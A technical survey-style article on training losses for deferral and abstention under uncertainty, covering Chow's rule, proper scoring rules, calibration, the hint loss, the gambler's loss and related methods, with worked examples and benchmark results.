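# Learning to defer under uncertainty: training losses that reward a model for deferring or abstaining when unsure

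## Background: when handing over a decision is better than guessing

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a model decides some cases itself and hands over the rest. For example, a classifier that checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia may be close to certain on most images, and nearly always right. On a blurred image, or one where a faint shadow could be an old scar, it does little better than chance, and the hospital would rather have a radiologist look. Sending every image to a radiologist would be expensive and would make the classifier pointless, so it needs a way to pick out the images worth passing on.

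A model can hand over a decision by deferring or by abstaining. When it defers, a target decides the case in its place. The target here is the radiologist; elsewhere it may be a larger model or, during training, the correct label itself. When it abstains, it gives no answer and nobody in particular takes over, as when a chatbot replies that it does not know. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, including partial refusals such as a hedged answer. The two forms are closely related mathematically. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as deferral to a single expert with a constant penalty. They differ once the target can be wrong, because the penalty for deferring then varies from case to case.

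### Why a right-or-wrong score rewards guessing

A classifier computes a score for every possible label and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, say 0.7 for pneumonia and 0.3 for healthy. Training adjusts the model to lower its log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the natural logarithm of the number the model gave to the correct label. If the patient does have pneumonia, the loss is 0.36 when the model gave pneumonia 0.7, 0.01 when it gave 0.99, and 4.6 when it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a very large loss. Language models learn from the same loss in their first stage of training, with the next word of a text as the label.

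Most tests then ignore those numbers and report accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which leaving a question blank guarantees a zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove more generally that if the grader gives only 1 or 0, and gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

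Kalai and colleagues use the example of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on it than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

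### Chow's rule

Abstaining makes sense only if an error costs more than silence. Let a right answer cost nothing, an error cost 1, and abstaining cost d, the deferral price, which lies between 0 and 1. Answering costs 1 − p on average, and abstaining costs d for certain. The model should therefore answer when 1 − p is smaller than d, which is to say when

p > 1 − d.

This is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation, derived it in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques; the anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints that paper and its 1970 sequel. Chow gave separate costs to a correct reading (w_c), a reject (w_r) and a misreading (w_m). With these costs the machine should accept its best guess when the guess has a probability above

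(w_m − w_r) / (w_m − w_c).

With a loss of 0 for a correct answer, d for a rejection and 1 for an error, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer is 1 − d. Rejected characters went to a second scan or to manual inspection, so Chow's "reject" was in practice a deferral. However, Chow's model gave every rejection the same loss and left out what the inspector did next.

Chow's 1970 paper shows that the error rate among accepted cases cannot exceed d, because the machine accepts a case only if its error probability is at most d. With n possible labels, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 1/n, so the machine never rejects a case when d is above 1 − 1/n. An X-ray classifier with two labels, for example, never rejects a case when d is above 0.5. Chow also showed that rejection gets steadily less efficient as errors become rarer. When d is 0.1, removing one more error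 takes about ten more rejections, nine of them cases that the machine would have classified correctly.

All of this assumes that p is the true probability. Chow acknowledged in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise in printed characters are usually hard to get. According to Mao's history of the field, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) replaced the single threshold with several to deal with errors in the estimated probabilities.

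Papers on language models usually write the rule as a marking scheme: +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero exactly when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The two forms are related by d = 1/(1 + λ), because a right answer earns 1 + λ marks more than a wrong answer and 1 mark more than a blank.

| Penalty λ | Answer if p exceeds | Equivalent price d | Average marks for answering at p = 0.8 |
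|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA with these three penalties and stated the marking scheme in each question. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all frontier models of 2025. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before they answer, sets the penalty at 4, which makes the threshold 0.8, but doesn't tell the systems the scheme. A low score on this test may therefore only mean that the vendor tuned its product for a different threshold.

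### Coverage and selective accuracy

A model that is allowed to abstain should be evaluated on both coverage, the share of cases it answers itself, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on those cases.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark whose index runs from −100 to 100. The testing firm Artificial Analysis says a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of λ = 1 for each wrong answer. On the version in use before October 2026, the firm listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% of all questions right and an index of 43. That implies the model got roughly 24% wrong and left 9% unanswered, for a coverage of 91% and a selective accuracy of about 74%. With λ = 3, the same answers would have scored 67 − 72 = −5, slightly below the 0 for leaving every question unanswered.

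Selective accuracy means little without coverage, since a model can reach 100% by answering one easy question. Researchers therefore plot selective accuracy against coverage as they vary the threshold for answering. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, measures how far a model's curve falls short of that of an oracle that answers every case it will get right before any it will get wrong. If a model is right on 80% of cases, the oracle's selective accuracy stays at 100% until coverage reaches 80%, then declines. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained with one fixed penalty gets only a single point on such a curve.

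### Calibration is different from ranking

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that the model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right, so that answers given at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues recount that the statistician Dawid set this requirement for weather forecasters, meaning that it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

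The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 answers at 0.6 confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10.

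Ranking concerns only whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, with confidence 0.99 in each right answer and 0.95 in each wrong one. It ranks its answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated because its average confidence is 0.974 and its accuracy is only 0.6. Its ECE is about 0.37 if all ten answers fall in one bin. Under a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 0.9, so the model answers everything and scores 6 − 36 = −30. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would keep the six right answers and remove all four errors.

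If the model now gives 0.6 to all ten questions, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing among them because any threshold accepts all or none. This is why Rabanser argues that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Good ranking is enough if someone can tune the threshold on labelled cases, but applying Chow's threshold without tuning also requires calibration.

### Scores that make honesty pay

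A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The Brier score is the simplest example. If the model states a confidence q, the score is (1 − q)² when its answer is right and q² when it is wrong, and lower is better. With a true probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. For p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 at q = 0.7, 0.25 at q = 0.5, and 0.30 at q = 1. Log loss is also proper, but the absolute difference between q and the outcome is not. For p = 0.7, its expected value is lowest at q = 1, so it rewards overconfidence.

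The leftover term p(1 − p) is zero both when the model is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A language model trained only on the Brier score or log loss of its stated confidence can therefore get a perfect score by giving a false answer with a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only on log loss ended with an ECE of 0.005 and an accuracy of zero.

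Chow's rule leads to a repair. Choose a threshold t and pay 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when p exceeds t. Let the model state one confidence q, and let it answer at every threshold up to q. Adding up its pay over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 if the answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubled, this equals

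v − (q − v)²,

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That is a point for being right, minus the Brier score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this reward. Its expected value is p² − (q − p)², so the model does best by being right as often as it can and then reporting p honestly. An honest confidence is thus the one that serves a user well who has not yet decided how much an error costs.

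### The label that data sets lack

The central difficulty is that data sets record the correct answer but not how confident a model should be. An X-ray in a training set is labelled "pneumonia" or "healthy", without a confidence level such as 0.7. A radiologist could not supply that number either, because it depends on how much the particular model can extract from the image, and a weaker model should be less confident about the same image.

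Proper scoring rules partly avoid this problem, because they need only the outcome. If 70% of the images that look alike to the model show pneumonia, log loss over those images is lowest when the model gives each of them 0.7. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument for language models. If the total probability a model puts on its likelier outputs differed from their share of the training text, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so a model near the minimum should be roughly calibrated in that respect. But both arguments are about averages over many cases. A large network can memorise a finite training set, and log loss on memorised examples is lowest when the model gives each example's label a probability of 1.0, however ambiguous the image.

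Researchers disagree about how to obtain a usable measure of confidence. Some set a penalty for deferring during training, so that the model learns when deferring is worthwhile. The hint loss, which gives a model part of the correct answer in return for a penalty, takes this approach, as do rewards that score abstaining between a right answer and a wrong one. Others have the model state its confidence and score that number against whether the answer was right. The oldest approach trains an ordinary model and applies a threshold to its probabilities afterwards. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri objected in 2016, as Mao recounts, that thresholding is generally suboptimal unless the underlying predictor is already the best possible one. Defenders of thresholding can answer that log loss is itself a proper scoring rule, and that an ordinary model's probabilities may already be good enough.

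## Asking for the correct answer at a price: the hint loss

One way to work around the missing confidence labels is to show the network part of the correct answer during training and penalize it for the help. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced the idea by describing an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. A sensible student asks for hints only when unsure, so the examiner can use the number of hints to estimate roughly how sure the student was of each answer.

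The hint loss lets a classifier partially defer to the correct label during training, and this partial deferral is called a hint. The label isn't available once the classifier is in use, so the classifier can't receive hints. The number that set the size of the hint during training then serves as the classifier's confidence.

### How the loss works

DeVries and Taylor add a confidence branch to an ordinary image classifier. The branch consists of one or more extra layers that take the same features as input as the layer that scores the labels. For each image, the network outputs label probabilities, p, and a single confidence value, c, between 0 and 1.

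During training, the loss uses a mixture of the network's prediction and the correct answer:

p' = c·p + (1 − c)·y,

where y gives the correct label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the network gives pneumonia 0.7. With c = 1 the mixture is just the network's own prediction. With c = 0.6 it gives pneumonia 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82, and with c = 0 it is the correct answer.

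The task loss is the log loss of this mixture, −log p' for the correct label. By itself it would be lowest at c = 0 on every image, so DeVries and Taylor add a charge for hints. The total is

L = −log p' − λ log c.

The penalty for hints is zero at c = 1 and grows without limit as c approaches 0. The weight λ scales this penalty. It is unrelated to the λ in the marking schemes above, which was the penalty for a wrong answer.

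The training data has no confidence labels, so the signal for c has to come from the task loss. From here on, p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Lowering c reduces the task loss at a rate of (1 − p)/p' and increases the penalty for using hints at a rate of λ/c. When p is low, the task loss falls faster than the penalty rises, so training pushes c down. When p is high, the penalty rises faster and training pushes c up.

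The confidence branch must produce c from the image without the label, so it can keep the total loss low only by responding to features that tend to go with large errors, such as blur or a faint shadow. In effect, it has to predict the network's own loss to set a hint that lowers the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds.

### The best confidence for one example

The mixture gives the correct label a probability of 1 − c(1 − p). The best c is the one at which the saving and the extra charge balance:

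(1 − p) / (1 − c(1 − p)) = λ / c.

Solving for c gives

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)),

with a cap at 1.

When λ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the total loss is lowest at a c of about 0.18, which raises the mixture to 0.91. The task loss is then 0.10 and the hint penalty 0.17, for a total of 0.27. The total would be 0.69 with no hint and 0.47 with an almost complete hint (c = 0.01).

When p exceeds 1/(1 + λ), which is about 0.91 here, any hint increases the loss, so the best c is 1. When p is lower, the best hint raises the mixture to exactly 1/(1 + λ), however bad the original prediction was. This resembles Chow's rule with a deferral penalty of λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.09, except that the hint grows gradually as p falls.

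| Probability p of the correct label | Best c at λ = 1 | Best c at λ = 0.1 | Best c at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Even for a completely wrong prediction, the best c is λ/(1 + λ), not 0. The formula treats each example separately, which a real network can't do because it has one set of weights for all images, and images that look alike may have different labels.

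### Why confidence drifts to 1

When DeVries and Taylor used a fixed λ, c often converged to 1 for every image during training. Once a large network has memorised its training set, every training image has a p above 0.91, so by the formula its best c is 1. The confidence branch then has no examples where a low c reduces the loss. The network will still make mistakes on new images, but its confidence can no longer be used to predict them.

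DeVries and Taylor fix this by setting a budget, β, for the average of −log c. After each update, training raises λ if the average is above β and lowers λ if it is below, so the penalty for hints shrinks when the network uses too few of them. They used β = 0.3 in their image tests and found that values between 0.1 and 1 made little difference to the results. For example, a batch meets a budget of 0.3 if one image in eight has a c of 0.09 and the rest have a c of 1.

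λ can change quickly. Nielsen's public implementation, *Source code for neodroidvision.classification.loss_functions.confidence_loss*, starts λ at 0.1 and changes it by about 1% per update. At that rate, λ can fall to a twentieth of its starting value in about 300 updates, less than one pass through 50,000 images in batches of 128.

But the budget fixes the total amount of doubt in advance, even if the network classifies every training image correctly. In that case, λ keeps falling until hints reduce the loss on images where the network already gives the correct class a high probability. At λ = 0.01, for example, the best c for an image with p = 0.95 is only 0.20. DeVries and Taylor saw this when they trained large networks on small data sets. Once no misclassified images were left, the networks began to give low confidence to easy ones, and the confidence estimates quickly got worse.

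They therefore made the training images harder, so that some errors remained. They cropped and flipped images at random and used Cutout, their earlier technique for masking a random region of each image. They suggest that stopping training early might have a similar effect.

### Taking free labels

DeVries and Taylor found that a network may rely on hints for the labels of difficult images and never learn the complex boundary between the classes.

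Under ordinary log loss, the gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, so the network learns most from the images it gets most wrong. With the best hint, the size is only λp. At λ = 0.1, this is 0.05 instead of 0.5 for an image with p = 0.5, and 0.001 instead of 0.99 for an image with p = 0.01. The network therefore gets almost no correction on its worst predictions and keeps needing hints for those images.

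This is a legitimate way to lower the loss, as DeVries and Taylor acknowledge, and it can be useful when the difficult images are outliers or have wrong labels. But the loss treats an image that nobody could classify the same way as one the network has not learned yet. They therefore give hints on only half of each batch, so that difficult images in the other half still produce the ordinary training signal and move the boundary. In Nielsen's code, a random draw decides whether each image can get a hint, and an image without one counts as having c = 1 and incurs no penalty. An image with p = 0.01 then exerts an average push of about 0.5.

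Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, which applied the hint loss to each word of a translation. Their model kept requesting hints on difficult examples, so they kept the half-batch rule. They also found that hints early in training caused a significant drop in performance, and they started with a high λ that decayed over time. In sound event detection, *Power Pooling Operators and Confidence Learning for Semi-Supervised Sound Event Detection* (2020) avoids the problem by training the classifier first and then freezing it, so that hints can't keep it from learning difficult cases. The confidence branch is then trained alone for five passes through the data.

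A software library's version of the loss may leave out some of these repairs, so it's worth checking the code. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.conf* uses a fixed weight, 1 by default, with no budget and no half-batch rule. It also sums the task loss over a batch but averages the penalty for hints. With the default weight, the effective λ in a batch of 128 is 1/128, or about 0.008, and the penalty gets weaker relative to the task loss as the batch gets larger.

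Recent work on language models also uses hints, but without a penalty for using them. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training schedule adds a hint from a reference solution only when all of the model's attempts at a question earn the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. The model doesn't choose whether to get a hint, so its use of hints doesn't measure its confidence.

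Even with such training, success with a hint may not carry over to answering without one. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a model succeeds with probability P when it has the hint, it succeeds with probability at least P·e^(−ρ) without it. The model's reliance on the hint, ρ, is the average log ratio of the probability of its correct solutions with the hint to their probability without it. If P is 0.8, a reliance of 0.1 guarantees a success rate of at least 0.72 without the hint, but a reliance of 1 guarantees only 0.29.

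### Related losses for predicting numbers

Two groups had developed a similar trade for regression, where the network predicts a number, such as the distance to each point in a photograph. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, have the network output both a prediction and a variance σ², and minimise

(error)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

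A large variance reduces the weight on the error but increases the second term. For a single example, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict the size of its errors without any labels for uncertainty.

*Pairing an arbitrary regressor with an artificial neural network estimating aleatoric uncertainty* (Gurevich and Stuke, 2017) generalises this to any regression loss. In one version, a second network outputs a certainty z, and the two networks together minimise (loss × z) − λ log z. The best z is λ divided by the expected loss, so a user can recover the expected loss as λ/z. Solving the hint formula for 1 − p gives an expression of the same form, λ/((1 + λ)c), whenever c is below 1. DeVries and Taylor say the regression losses do not transfer well to classification, so they mix in the label instead of discounting the error.

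Discounting also weakens the signal from difficult examples. Gurevich and Stuke present this as an advantage because it lets the network fit the less noisy parts of the data better. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that it can also hurt the fit. They trained a network on a simple sine wave with very little noise. With plain squared error, it reached the best fit in 100,000 updates, but with the variance loss, it still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million. The network had assigned a high variance to the part it had not yet learned, so that part contributed less and less to training.

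In a test on predicting the motion of objects, the variance loss gave little weight to the most important examples, the ones that captured physical interactions. Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some of the weight of difficult examples. An exponent of 0.5 generally gave the best compromise. Like the half-batch rule, this method restores part of the ordinary training signal and keeps the uncertainty estimate.

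### Tests on noisy and unfamiliar data

DeVries and Taylor first tried the loss on artificial data sets of 500 points in a plane, arranged in an XOR pattern, in which each of two classes occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square. The network gave low confidence where the classes overlapped and high confidence where there was only one class. As they added noise with the budget fixed at 0.3, the lowest confidence rose. The formula suggests that this happens because more noise makes hints worthwhile on more points, so the budget rule raises λ, which raises the lowest value the best c can take, λ/(1 + λ).

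Their main experiments tested whether c could detect out-of-distribution images, meaning images of a kind the network had not seen in training. They trained three types of network (DenseNet, WideResNet and VGG13) on either SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, or CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as dogs and ships. The out-of-distribution images came from three other collections of objects and scenes. Each result is an average over five runs.

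For comparison, they trained the same networks without a confidence branch and used the highest label probability as the confidence, a baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017. The main measure was the false positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Network and training set | False positives, highest probability | False positives, learned c | Classification error without the branch | Classification error with the branch |
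|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, SVHN | 12.2% | 4.2% | 2.89% | 2.77% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 15.7% | 5.3% | 2.77% | 2.66% |
| VGG13, SVHN | 14.2% | 4.3% | 3.05% | 2.98% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 40.9% | 28.9% | 4.17% | 4.39% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 36.1% | 23.3% | 3.25% | 3.46% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 5.28% | 5.44% |

The learned confidence did better with every network on both data sets. The largest improvement in percentage points was for VGG13 on CIFAR-10, from 41.6% to 19.2%. With the branch, classification error was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and slightly lower on SVHN for all three networks. DeVries and Taylor concluded that the branch neither harmed nor significantly improved classification.

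Results on images of pure noise were less consistent. For DenseNet and WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the learned confidence was again better than the baseline. For VGG13 it was much worse, raising the false positive rate from 20.7% to 65.7% on one type of noise and from 31.1% to 84.1% on another. The hint loss trains c only on familiar images, so it does not force c to be low on images unlike them. Success on unfamiliar photographs depends on how the features that signal difficulty in training happen to respond to new kinds of image.

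DeVries and Taylor also compared their method with ODIN, which Liang and colleagues had recently published. ODIN flattens the label probabilities and slightly alters each image in the direction that makes the predicted label more probable. The alteration affects familiar images more, which makes them easier to separate from unfamiliar ones. To make the comparison fair, DeVries and Taylor also altered images for their own method, in the direction that raises c. For both methods, they chose the size of the alteration using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, so the results assume that the tester has samples of the kinds of unfamiliar images the detector will be used on.

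With this addition, the learned confidence beat ODIN in five of six cases. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, its false positive rate was 11.2%, compared with 20.2% for ODIN. ODIN did better only for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, with a rate of 7.8% against 16.2%. ODIN also works on an already trained network, whereas the hint loss requires training with the extra branch. Later benchmarks, such as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), still include the hint loss.

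### Choosing a threshold without unfamiliar images

A detector needs a threshold, but its developers may have no unfamiliar images to tune it on. DeVries and Taylor proposed using familiar images that the network misclassifies instead. The developer finds the value of c that best separates right answers from wrong ones on labelled images held out from training, then uses that value as the threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images.

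They tested this on CIFAR-10 using detection error, the average of the share of familiar images rejected and the share of unfamiliar images accepted. Tuning the threshold on mistakes instead of truly unfamiliar images raised the error from 9.1% to 10.8% for VGG13, from 9.7% to 10.6% for WideResNet, and from 10.9% to 12.7% for DenseNet. The thresholds tuned on mistakes were always higher, so the detector tended to reject too many images.

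The baseline lost less from the substitution, at most 0.6 percentage points. With DenseNet, its error was 11.8%, lower than the 12.7% for the learned confidence. Part of the learned confidence's advantage in the main tests therefore depended on having unfamiliar images to set the threshold.

### Translation and safety cases

Lu and colleagues tested whether confidence learned with the hint loss could identify a translation model's mistakes. They asked two graduate students to mark the wrong words in translations of 250 Chinese sentences. The learned confidence separated right words from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the model's highest word probability. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off, reached 0.87 but needed far more computation.

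Lu and colleagues also compared the average confidence over whole sentences with professional translators' quality ratings. For English to German, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the average word probability. For Romanian to English, it was 0.57, compared with 0.53. A strong system trained on human quality ratings reached 0.27 and 0.76 on the same two tests, so quality labels were still worth collecting when the budget allowed.

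Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) considered the hint loss for a more demanding use, monitoring autonomous systems, in a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The report gives templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. In their design, separate guards monitor a machine-learning component and trigger a recovery action when something looks wrong, such as slowing a vehicle when its image classifier has low confidence. They discuss several ways to obtain that confidence measure, including the hint loss.

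They thought a learned confidence could contribute to a safety case but was unlikely to be enough by itself, partly because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence, so a single fault could corrupt both. They also found the budget's fixed amount of doubt hard to justify, because confidence should be high on every example if the classes are clearly separated.

Bloomfield and colleagues also warned that c is not a probability and that its scale depends on the training settings. For an example with p = 0.8, the formula gives a best c of 0.45 at λ = 0.1 and 0.05 at λ = 0.01. A threshold that works for one network may therefore be useless for another, and they concluded that developers would have to test and justify the threshold again after every change to the model.

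## Abstaining at a price: from image classifiers to language models

A model trained with the hint loss can't decline a case. It outputs a confidence value, and someone has to decide later what to do when that value is low. An abstention loss makes "I don't know" one of the model's choices during training and rewards it more than an error but less than a right answer. For an image classifier, this usually requires one extra label. An X-ray classifier that chooses between "pneumonia" and "healthy" gets a third option, "abstain", and its three outputs add up to 1.

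### The gambler's loss

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treated classification as a horse race. A gambler divides a stake of 1 among m horses, one for each label, and can keep part of it in reserve. Each unit bet on the winner pays o units, bets on the other horses pay nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. If the correct label is y, the gambler ends the race with

o·b_y + b_abstain,

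where b_y is the bet on y and b_abstain is the reserve. The network's outputs are the bets, and training maximises the average logarithm of this sum. The logarithm suits a gambler who reinvests everything, because wealth then multiplies from race to race. It also makes it ruinous to stake everything on one horse that might lose, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

The payoff o has to be between 1 and the number of labels, m, for the best reserve to depend on the image. If o is below 1, even a bet on a certain winner loses money, so the gambler should keep everything. If o is above m, the gambler can bet the same amount on every horse and make a profit whichever one wins, so a reserve is never worthwhile.

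With two labels, the best reserve has a simple formula. If the likelier label has a true probability of p, the gambler should keep

o(1 − p) / (o − 1),

with a cap at 1, and bet the rest on that label. The reserve reaches 1 when p falls to 1/o, so betting is worthwhile only when p is above 1/o. That is Chow's rule with a deferral price of 1 − 1/o.

| Probability p of the likelier label | Best reserve at o = 1.2 | Best reserve at o = 1.5 | Best reserve at o = 1.8 |
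|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With more labels, the network can also hedge by splitting its bet. Suppose a digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, and the payoff o is 2.6. Betting half on each returns 1.3 either way, so the best reserve is zero, even though the network cannot distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues used this payoff to get their best single model for house-number digits. In theory, then, that model's reserve should identify images that could be any of many digits but miss those equally likely to be either of two.

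The gambler's loss is closely related to the hint loss. Let c be the share of the stake that the network bets, and p_y the share of those bets that goes on the correct label. Then b_y = c·p_y and b_abstain = 1 − c, and training maximises

log(o·c·p_y + 1 − c).

At o = 1, the gambler's objective is the logarithm of the hint loss's mixture, so maximising it is the same as minimising the hint loss's task term. But at that payoff a winning bet only returns the stake, so the network can never do better than to bet nothing. DeVries and Taylor therefore needed a separate penalty, −λ log c, to stop c from falling to 0. Liu and colleagues instead raise o, so that a winning bet returns more than the stake.

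For a single training image with a fixed p_y, the gambler's loss is lowest at c = 1 if p_y is above 1/o and at c = 0 if it is below, whereas the best hint grows gradually. The intermediate reserves in the table arise because images that look alike to the network can have different labels. The network therefore learns to abstain by losing bets on the training set, and once it has memorised every label, it no longer loses any.

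After training, a developer can choose any coverage by putting a threshold on b_abstain. Liu and colleagues gradually turned a handwritten 9 upside down. The network called it a 9 at first, a 5 partway round and a 6 at the end, and its reserve peaked each time the label changed. They also trained a network on two overlapping clouds of points and tested it on a third cloud far from both. The network rejected the third cloud about as readily as points on the boundary between the first two, whereas an ordinary network, judged by how spread out its label probabilities were, rejected it only after most other points.

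Liu and colleagues suggest that their loss leads the network to separate the classes better, which would make even a simple threshold work well. They don't think the reserve itself explains their results, because when they ignored it and rejected digits whose highest label probability from the same network was low, they rejected almost the same images. The payoff, o, still needs tuning, because a low value improved rejection but made results more variable. On harder data sets, a low value also sometimes made the network abstain on everything unless training began with ordinary log loss.

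### Coverage targets and past predictions

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, has the developer set a target coverage, such as 80% of images, rather than a penalty for each abstention. The network gives each image a selection score between 0 and 1, and the loss is an average over the images, weighted by these scores. This loss alone would lead the network to select only the easiest images, so training adds a penalty whenever the average score falls below the target.

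Apart from the penalty, training therefore lowers an image's score if its loss is above the weighted average and raises it if its loss is below. With a target coverage of 80%, this can push a network to reject a fifth of its images even if it could classify nearly all of them correctly. Liu and colleagues object that developers have to retrain the network to change its coverage.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, used the network's own earlier predictions as the signal. They first designed the method to handle wrong labels. When they randomised the labels of 40% of CIFAR-10, an ordinary network at its best predicted the true label for about 80% of the training images before it memorised the wrong labels, so its early predictions were more accurate than the labels it was learning from.

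In the version that can abstain, each image has a target t, which starts at 1. By default it stays there for the first 60 passes through the data. After that, every pass replaces t with 0.9t + 0.1p, where p is the probability that the network currently gives the image's label. The loss is

−t log p − (1 − t) log p_abstain.

Suppose the network keeps giving the label of an ambiguous X-ray a probability of 0.5. After ten passes of averaging, t has dropped to 0.67, and the loss is now lowest when the network assigns 0.67 to the label and 0.33 to abstaining. Nobody has to choose a payoff or a coverage. But an image that the network has already memorised when the averaging starts keeps a target near 1, no matter how ambiguous it is. The length of the opening phase therefore partly determines how much the network abstains.

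### The hint loss with a controller

Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, wanted climate models that make a forecast only when conditions allow a good one, for example during a strong El Niño. They call their loss NotWrong:

−log(p_y + p_abstain) − α log(1 − p_abstain).

The first term is low if the network is either correct or abstains, and the second penalizes abstaining. With p_y = c·p and p_abstain = 1 − c, the loss becomes −log(c·p + 1 − c) − α log c, which is exactly the hint loss with α in place of λ. An extra label and a separate confidence branch are thus two ways to implement the same loss.

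The two methods set the penalty differently. DeVries and Taylor fix a budget for the average of −log c, while Barnes and Barnes fix the share of examples on which the network abstains. To reach that share, Barnes and Barnes adjust α with a PID controller, which responds to the current gap from the target, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. With a target of 90% abstention, the network answers only about three examples in a batch of 32, and the controller became unstable. They therefore measured the abstention rate over six batches at a time.

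Barnes and Barnes based NotWrong on an earlier abstention loss by Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019), which in the same notation is −c log p − α log c. Like Gurevich and Stuke's regression loss, this earlier loss discounts the error instead of mixing in the label. NotWrong was more accurate than the earlier loss on all three of Barnes and Barnes's climate tasks, which fits DeVries and Taylor's view that discounting does not transfer well to classification. Barnes and Barnes think NotWrong pushes harder towards the correct label, but they left the question for later work.

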